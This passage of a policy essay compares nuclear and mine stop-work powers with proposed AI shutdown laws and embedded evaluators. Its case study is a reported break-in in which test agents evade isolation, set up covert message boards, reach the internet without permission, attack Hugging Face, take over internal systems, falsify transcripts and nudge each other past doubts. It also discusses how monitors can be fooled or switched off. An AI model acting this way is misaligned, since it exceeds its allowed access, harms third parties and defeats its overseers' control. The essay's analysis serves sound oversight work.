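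Companies presumably agree to these holds to stay on good terms with the government. An informal hold can be as fast as any order, but a company that agrees to one has nothing to appeal. Outsiders also can't judge the reasons for it, whereas the NRC's letters are at least public.

This may change soon. President Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about advanced AI, reportedly including how to respond to incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Its report would be due in early 2027.

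State laws mostly help officials find out about problems and penalise companies afterwards. California's main AI law, signed in September 2025, created a channel for companies and the public to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protected whistleblowers, and let the attorney general enforce civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). An Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills, one on independent organisations that assess AI models and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts how the state could make sure a dangerous model gets shut down, which suggests he didn't think it already could.

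### Two bills in the House

Two House bills from July 2026 would create a federal stop-work power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representative Ted Lieu of California sponsored the bill. The press reported it on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

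The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
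- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

These triggers are oddly uneven. The Secretary could move early against a deceptive model, because one hidden action would be enough even if nobody was harmed. But if testers found that a model was very good at helping people make biological weapons, the Secretary would have to wait, because a dangerous ability does not count as an incident. A mine inspector could act on the danger alone.

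An incident also counts only if it happens outside red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for flaws) "or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover it. The Secretary might answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which this evidently wasn't. Settling this for the first time during an emergency would be awkward.

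An order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down entirely, in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

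The bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting one. A mine operator knows what it has to fix to get a withdrawal order lifted, but an AI company would have to persuade the Secretary or win in court.

The duty to prepare for a shutdown may be the most useful part of the bill. The department would have to require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, and to consider gentler measures, such as slowing it down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or a power company may by then depend on the model. The NRC has a similar worry about stopping a reactor. Colgan and colleagues complained that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision, but this applies less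 to the bill than to the other proposals.

The bill covers only companies that sell access to their technology and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that kept its most powerful model for its own use might therefore not be covered.

The rival bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

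This bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act before anyone is harmed, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to do so by giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The order could cover all or part of the model's development, internal use or release. It would also apply to later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

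Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The Secretary should normally have warned the company first and given it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The order binds the company as soon as the company receives it. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, which the Commerce Department runs itself, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, or a week after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed for as long as the risk persists.

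Until the final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore be shut down for six weeks with no other appeal outside the department that ordered the shutdown. The strip-mining law in *Hodel* offered operators quicker relief. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Choosing the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, could create a conflict of interest like the one the Interior Department once had over mining. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would give technical advice, but the Secretary could order a halt, or decline to order one, without the Under Secretary's agreement.

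### The verifier's 72 hours

The nearest thing to an inspector in the FRONTIER Act is an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department would license. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire one for continuing assessment. The verifier would have a right to timely access to the company's staff, records and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months.

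If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The verifier has no power to stop the work. Three days is a long time when a risk is imminent, and the Secretary then has no deadline for deciding. State attorneys general who sign up for the verifiers' reports would also receive these referrals, so the department couldn't easily ignore one without outsiders knowing.

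The bill gives verifiers a reason to speak up. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier identified the failing and the developer ignored its advice. This partly addresses the worry that inspectors will go easy on companies they know. The protection from lawsuits is less well aimed, because it covers claims for losses from a catastrophe. That helps a verifier that missed the danger, but doesn't clearly help one that raised a false alarm and made its client lose six weeks of work.

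The bill would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through one of these orders, and a company could sue over any attempt to bypass them. That would probably end many of the informal holds that ARI described, which would be a gain for due process. But if the Secretary hesitated, no other federal official could restrict a model for that reason.

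### Blueprints outside Congress

ARI would give a similar power to senior federal officials in offices that the statute names, advised by technical staff. They could temporarily halt development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered it, but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Court delay would therefore help the developer under this plan but the government under the Kill Switch Act.

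Federal examiners would check each developer from the start, with a standing oversight team like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Private verifiers might share the work later if there were enough good ones. Examiners would have to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's own safety framework addressed. Their report could be the basis for an emergency order, but someone else would issue it.

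ARI expects that officials would rarely need the emergency power, because each developer's framework would have to state in advance the conditions for stopping, much as a reactor's technical specifications do. ARI also proposes that if the developer and the government dispute whether a safeguard is good enough, development or deployment should halt until they settle it. A reactor keeps running during such a dispute, and ARI's rule would have changed the outcome at Davis-Besse. But the rule might also let an official stop a company for weeks by disputing a safeguard, without meeting the emergency test.

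California's Government Operations Agency published the state's proposals in a report on 18 November 2026. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor, the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for containing a model and shutting it down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In the press release, this power belongs to "the state", with no named official, time limit or route of appeal.

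The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would restrict this work at every company, even if no one had found an imminent danger at any of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

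The federal FRONTIER Act could undercut this plan. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. These restrictions don't mention shutdown orders, but they cover much of the information a state would need before issuing one.

Another document from the same week, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), concentrates on examiners. It proposes that federal agencies draw up a common scale of hazard levels within six months, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, on the model of federal oversight of big banks and nuclear plants. The document also cites the Defense Department, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee weapons production. The examiners' main job, much like a resident inspector's, would be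 to verify that companies keep to the safeguards.

The table compares the European power with the four proposals that include a halt.

| Power | Who gives the order | Trigger | Speed and duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The Commission judges a restriction or recall necessary, for instance after evaluating the model | Usually after at least ten working days' notice; no fixed end | EU courts |
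| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident has occurred | Binding during any challenge; no time limit | The Secretary reconsiders within five days; a federal appeals court can review the order |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate; up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Departmental hearing, with a decision within 30 days; a court only after the final order |
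| ARI blueprint | Senior federal officials in named offices | Present or imminent severe harm | Immediate; 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | A court, on an expedited basis |
| California recommendations | "The state" | An emergency | Immediate; no duration in the governor's summary | None in the governor's summary |

### The evaluators already inside

While governments debate these powers, a few outsiders have started working inside AI companies by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how such embedded evaluators could work, usually in the developer's offices and with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and several of the others are at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders have mostly tested models through an external interface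 before release, which reveals little about how a company uses and controls its models internally.

The first such assessment took place in March 2026. One staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Three weeks is about 120 hours of ordinary working time. MSHA's inspectors spent far longer at Upper Big Branch and still missed serious hazards, so one useful visit shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

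In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

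In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These are pledges, and no law gives the evaluators a right to be there. Their access therefore depends largely on what the company has agreed to, whereas a resident inspector stays at a plant even if the owner dislikes the findings.

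Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to settle those terms in advance. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing anything else they asked for. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and disclose whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions.

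Publication puts pressure on a company, but it is slow. A danger that an evaluator finds in the first week of January might not appear in a quarterly report until the end of March. For anything urgent, the important question is whom the evaluator can tell. Charnock and colleagues set out four options:

- **No formal procedure.** The evaluators tell whomever they happen to be working with.
- **A designated senior employee.** The company names someone responsible for safety, who receives the findings.
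- **An independent oversight body.** The evaluators can go to the board of directors or something like it.
- **A government body.** The evaluators can take the concern outside the company.

They recommend involving the senior employee and the oversight body from the start. The employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or an equivalent, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that company's board. Particularly serious concerns would go to the government only if the other routes had failed, and only as the practice matures.

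That order of steps differs from the NRC's. A resident inspector works for the government, so the government knows about a concern as soon as the resident does. Under the GovAI plan, the first people to hear work for the company or supervise it, and the company would lose money by stopping. This risks repeating what happened at Centralia, where warnings were left to people who found them inconvenient.

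There is a practical argument for the GovAI sequence, though. Today the people who can stop an AI system within minutes work inside the company, and an evaluator who convinces the right manager doesn't need a statute, the Secretary or a judge. In a sudden emergency, the designated employee would often be quicker than any official in Washington, as long as he or she can be reached and has the authority to halt work. Charnock and colleagues ask for accountability, which doesn't necessarily include that authority. A company that took its pledge seriously could give its safety officer the authority to halt work, just as a reactor operator can shut down the plant.

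### Nobody on the spot

None of these proposals gives the individual inside the company the power to order a halt. The two bills give that power to a cabinet secretary, ARI's blueprint gives it to another senior official, and California's plan gives it to an unspecified part of the state government. The verifier under the FRONTIER Act and the examiner under ARI's blueprint have a duty to report, and the GovAI options are all ways of passing a concern to someone else. Every American proposal therefore relies on escalation, and the bills send the decision to a higher level than the NRC does, since the director of its reactor office can sign an order.

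The drafters may have had good reasons, but being stationed on site doesn't by itself rule out the power to halt work. Charnock and colleagues list other industries where outsiders work on the premises, including nuclear power, banking and meat production. Meat production is the exception among these in giving inspectors that power. Agriculture Department inspectors are in American slaughterhouses whenever the plants are killing animals, and federal regulations let them slow or stop the line and reject equipment without asking a court first. The plant can appeal to the inspector's supervisor afterwards. Stopping a line costs less and is safer than stopping a reactor, and the inspector can usually see the problem directly.

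## Whether an inspector inside an AI company should be able to stop work

An embedded evaluator who finds something dangerous inside an AI company can report it but can't make anyone stop. Whether that should change depends on how urgent the danger is, how much harm a mistaken halt would do, and whether inspectors notice dangers and act on them. Supporters of the mine inspector's power and supporters of escalation disagree about these same issues. The answers depend partly on what the inspector wants to halt.

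### What an inspector could halt

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the partly trained model, so they can usually stop the run and resume from the latest copy. A pause costs money mainly because the chips sit idle. If a run uses 100,000 chips worth $2 an hour each, a day's pause wastes $4.8 million, about five times the value of the electricity that a large reactor generates in a day. A half-hour pause wastes $100,000. The company can reduce the loss by giving the chips other work.

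| What stops | Who bears the cost | How to undo the halt |
|---|---|---|
| A group of running agents | The researchers who launched them | Launch them again, perhaps from the start |
| A training run | The company, through idle chips and a later model | Resume from the last saved copy |
| Internal use of a model | Staff who use it to write code, run experiments or watch other models | Switch it back on |
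| A planned release | The company, through lost sales, and customers who have to wait | Release it later |
| A model already on sale | The company and its customers, possibly including hospitals and power companies | Switch it back on, though customers keep their losses |

Stopping a group of AI agents is like clearing one passage of a mine, because the work is usually safer stopped than running. Withdrawing a model that a hospital relies on is more like shutting down a reactor, because the shutdown itself can hurt people. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from a Georgetown University research centre, similarly says that officials can cut off one chip or a whole data centre, and that the broader the halt, the more damage it may do to people unconnected with the incident.

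Even a narrow halt can take days to complete. On 19 July, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began stopping the tests that had caused it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. A mine inspector can walk down a passage and see that it is empty, but an AI inspector would have to trust the company's list of where a model is running.

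Restarting AI training can also be slow. In late August OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold. The engineers could presumably have restarted it, but they wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended and that the new safeguards worked.

### The case for an on-the-spot order

The case for giving an embedded evaluator the power to stop work is largely an inference from mining, and it starts with speed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the company needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how fast agents can act. The agents were meant to work separately, but one set up a message board that the others could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a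 thousand messages. If an evaluator had to explain this to a board member, who then had to explain it to an official, the agents would have moved on to something else by the time the official heard.

A mistaken pause also does little harm in most work inside a company, and OpenAI's new rules suggest it agrees. When one of its monitors raises an alert of the highest severity, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If an unproven alarm is enough for the company's own engineers to stop a run, it is hard to argue that an inspector should need much more evidence. But the company can lift its own pause whenever it likes, whereas it would have to persuade an inspector to lift theirs.

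Another worry is a conflict of interest like the Interior Department's. The people who can stop a training run today work for a company that is trying to finish ahead of its competitors. An outsider with no stake in the schedule might stop work that those employees would let continue.

### The case against

Very few people could judge this kind of danger alone. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors, which implies that there aren't enough now. But the shortage also weakens the case for escalation. The NRC can send a finding upward because it has pump and risk specialists in its offices. A cabinet secretary's staff may know less about AI agents than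 the evaluator who calls them, so passing the decision up could delay it without improving it.

AI also has no equivalent of the 5% methane reading. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Charnock and colleagues call the criteria for escalating a concern an important question but leave it open. The signs can be ambiguous, since agents that talk to one another may be doing what their developer designed them to do, and agents that attack software may be taking a hacking test. Agents can also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

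The NRC's old worry that operators would defer to an inspector could apply at an AI company too, though nobody seems to have tested this. A manager who is nervous about a launch might assume it is safe because the evaluator who could stop it hasn't objected. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern, that announcing a review without disclosing its findings may falsely reassure the public.

An inspector could also misuse the power. Delaying one company's training run by three weeks would greatly benefit a rival, and evaluators may later want jobs with rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets, but the same rule would reduce the temptation to order a halt that helps a future employer.

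Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. For example, an attacker or an AI system could get control of the switch and turn off a model that other people depend on. An inspector who has to give the order in person to a human engineer creates much less of this risk than a remote switch does.

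Delay would be expensive even if nobody abused the power. OpenAI says its own pause came at "significant cost". Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, still thinks short delays to finish safety testing are a reasonable compromise. He objects to coordinated slowdowns and to rules that would keep a model out of internal research for months. The cost therefore seems mainly a reason to limit how long an inspector's order can last.

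The most immediate objection is that companies let evaluators in voluntarily and could stop doing so. Charnock and colleagues expect that even a right to report findings to the government may make developers less willing to take part, and a right to halt work would presumably make them less willing still. METR said it knew, while investigating OpenAI, that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. A law that gave inspectors a right of entry, as Congress gave mine inspectors in 1941, would remove this objection.

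### Seeing without stopping

Some researchers think the inspector mainly needs to see what is happening. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes inspectors who could verify a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. They could read a company's messages, code, work logs and computer-use records "without requiring the powers of an operator", and would work alongside staff and question them. Choussat and Khoja point out that most AI companies already keep detailed logs, and some record employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors access might be simple.

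An evaluator with no power to give orders has already got a company to act. While visiting Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some of the company's AI agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, and an order could not have got it fixed much faster. But Anthropic had invited METR to look for such flaws and had every reason to fix this one, so the example doesn't show what a company would do if a repair meant missing a launch date.

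Dangerous work is harder for an inspector to detect if the company wants to hide it. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They say that the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The operator of the Upper Big Branch mine hid hazards even though inspectors could walk through the mine. An AI company could hide an experiment just by leaving it out of the logs it shared.

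### The Hugging Face break-in, step by step

The July 2026 incident is the best available case for testing these arguments, because OpenAI and METR have published detailed timelines. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents that drove the break-in used a model the company never intended to release, and they should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

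| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One posted a request for a missing file where others could read it | Nothing, as far as its report shows |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet during runs that should have had no access | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | They used the board during an ExploitGym test | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that it need not stop |
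| 4 to 7 July | Their activity knocked out the internal software service that hosted the board | Security staff repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | They built a new board and regained internet access | Nothing |
| 11 to 13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 and 20 July | They gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and then to link the agents to Hugging Face |

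Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

An inspector would have had the best chance to intervene on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call had an alert and had found its source, but decided that the test could continue. An inspector who saw the same alert could have overruled them on the spot, though it is far from certain that he would have. ExploitGym tests how well agents hack, so hacking by the agents may have looked normal. The sign of trouble was that supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other.

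Escalating on that date would also have been fast enough, because the agents didn't start breaking into Hugging Face until two weeks later. The NRC took half that time to shut down Peach Bottom. An evaluator could have gone to the company's safety chief on Monday and its board on Thursday. But the FRONTIER Act's verifier would probably have had nothing to refer to the government, because few people would have seen an imminent catastrophic risk in a message board.

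The July outage is a better argument for letting an inspector refuse a restart than for letting one stop work. The tests were already off on 5 July. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. The leaders responsible for the response hadn't understood that the board existed or what it meant, although an internal team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June. At Upper Big Branch, the longwall restarted as soon as the company had corrected its ventilation plan, with the coal dust still in place. Both halts ended when someone fixed the visible fault. An inspector who could refuse a restart until somebody explained why isolated agents were talking to each other might have prevented or at least delayed the break-in.

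By the technical report's timestamps, the agents first posted on the new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July, 72 hours and six minutes later. They had been extracting credentials from those servers since early that morning. A verifier who noticed the board at once but used the full 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act allows for a report would have reported it too late. An inspector with the power to stop work on the spot would have had time to act, but only if he had noticed the board. OpenAI's monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, weren't running on these tests. METR says the company launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody could have kept track of that many agents by watching a researcher work.

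Some warning signs developed more slowly and were easier to check. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the break-in, because some were impossible and the agents kept looking for ways around them. The results were presumably in the company's records, as the declining rock dust results were in MSHA's database. An evaluator who asked why about a fifth of the tasks had never been solved could have had the impossible ones removed without stopping any work.

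The incident partly supports the sceptics, because for most of those two months nobody with the power to stop the tests understood what the agents were doing. But on 27 June the people on call knew about the board and let the test run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that authority was also part of the problem.

### Designs between the two

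One compromise would let the inspector order a short hold, but only on a list of conditions that anyone could check. No source sets out this exact design. It combines the restriction in the NRC's 2005 delegation, which let executives order plants only to start procedures they had already written, with the automatic expiry in ARI's blueprint. The list might include:

- an agent reaching the internet from a run that should have no access
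- agents in separate runs exchanging messages
- an agent holding passwords that nobody gave it
- a run continuing after its monitor has failed

The inspector could stop that run for 24 hours, and the hold would lapse unless a senior official extended it. The on-call staff's findings on 27 June would have met the second condition without anyone having to predict an attack on another company. A mistaken hold would delay one group of researchers by a day, whereas the Utah order kept two scoops out of a mine for eight weeks.

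Agents may do something dangerous that nobody thought to put on the list. The list could also trigger too many stops. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common as one of its training runs went on, so an inspector applying the list strictly might stop a valuable run every few days. A 24-hour hold would often be too short. METR's investigators spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to work out what the agents had done. The official who extended the hold would still need people to do that work. Even so, a long list with a one-day limit is easier to defend than a vague power to halt anything dangerous.

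Another approach is to write the stopping conditions into the company's own safety framework, as technical specifications do for a reactor. OpenAI is already moving this way. It plans to set thresholds for how bad a model's behaviour can get during training before the company must step in, and it now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring rule is the most like a reactor's because work has to wait if a safety system isn't available, and it would have stopped the July tests before they began.

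An evaluator could check whether the company obeys these rules and publish the cases in which it doesn't. But the company writes the rules, decides whether their conditions have been met, and can change them when they become inconvenient, whereas a reactor's owner generally needs the NRC's approval for such changes. Davis-Besse's licence required a shutdown for a leak that nobody could find while the reactor was running. Similarly, a rule about dangerous behaviour won't help much if the monitors miss the behaviour.

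The remaining design keeps the decision with a senior official but ensures the official is always available, as the NRC does for an imminent attack. An AI version would need a named person at the company and another in government, both with deputies, and regular drills. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, such an official would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which step would end it with the least disruption, who controls that step, and how to check that it worked. An evaluator inside the company could answer several of these questions in advance.

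OpenAI has part of this in place for its own staff. Its monitoring system should notify people within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so in the worst cases a run might continue for about an hour. That would have been quick enough in July. A government official could hardly match that speed without technical staff on duty overnight, and the United States has no agency with that job. An hour matters much less for releases, and escalation suits them well because everyone knows the date weeks ahead. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a company releases a new model.

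### A monitor that halts work by itself

An automated system could watch far more agents than any person. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the meantime, it is building a way to end a test if the people it pages don't answer. It also claims its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied closely, and the next one may look different.

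Some automated halts would work like a reactor trip. A program that ends a run whenever an agent contacts a forbidden address checks a defined quantity against a set limit, with no need to interpret the agent's intent. The company can test it beforehand, and it will respond the same way every time. Mine law has a close equivalent in the operator's duty to clear people out when methane reaches 1.5%.

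A system that reads an agent's reasoning and decides whether the agent is planning something it shouldn't is more like an inspector. It has to judge intentions from incomplete evidence, so it will sometimes be wrong. If a company launches 10,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand, it will interrupt ten harmless runs a day. That is tolerable for short tests, but much less so for a training run that costs $4.8 million a day. Other AI systems may also be able to fool the monitor, which is itself an AI system. In July, an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A monitor built from a similar model might be no harder to persuade.

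An AI company could copy the reactor's independent channels by using monitors from different developers and stopping a run only when enough of them agree. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, though. The company could also let the monitors stop a run but require a person to approve the restart, which would add human judgement at the step where it was missing between 5 and 7 July.

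A machine's order would probably not count as an inspector's order under current mine law, because the judgement has to be the inspector's own, as the Cumberland Coal ruling showed. An automated halt works better as something the company is required to have, with a human inspector checking that it works and that nobody has turned it off.

That check matters because the agents themselves might turn it off. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that got into the company's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A reactor's protection system is separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that one fault doesn't disable both. An evaluator could test whether an AI company has the same separation by asking it to shut down a harmless run while other agents try to keep the run going.
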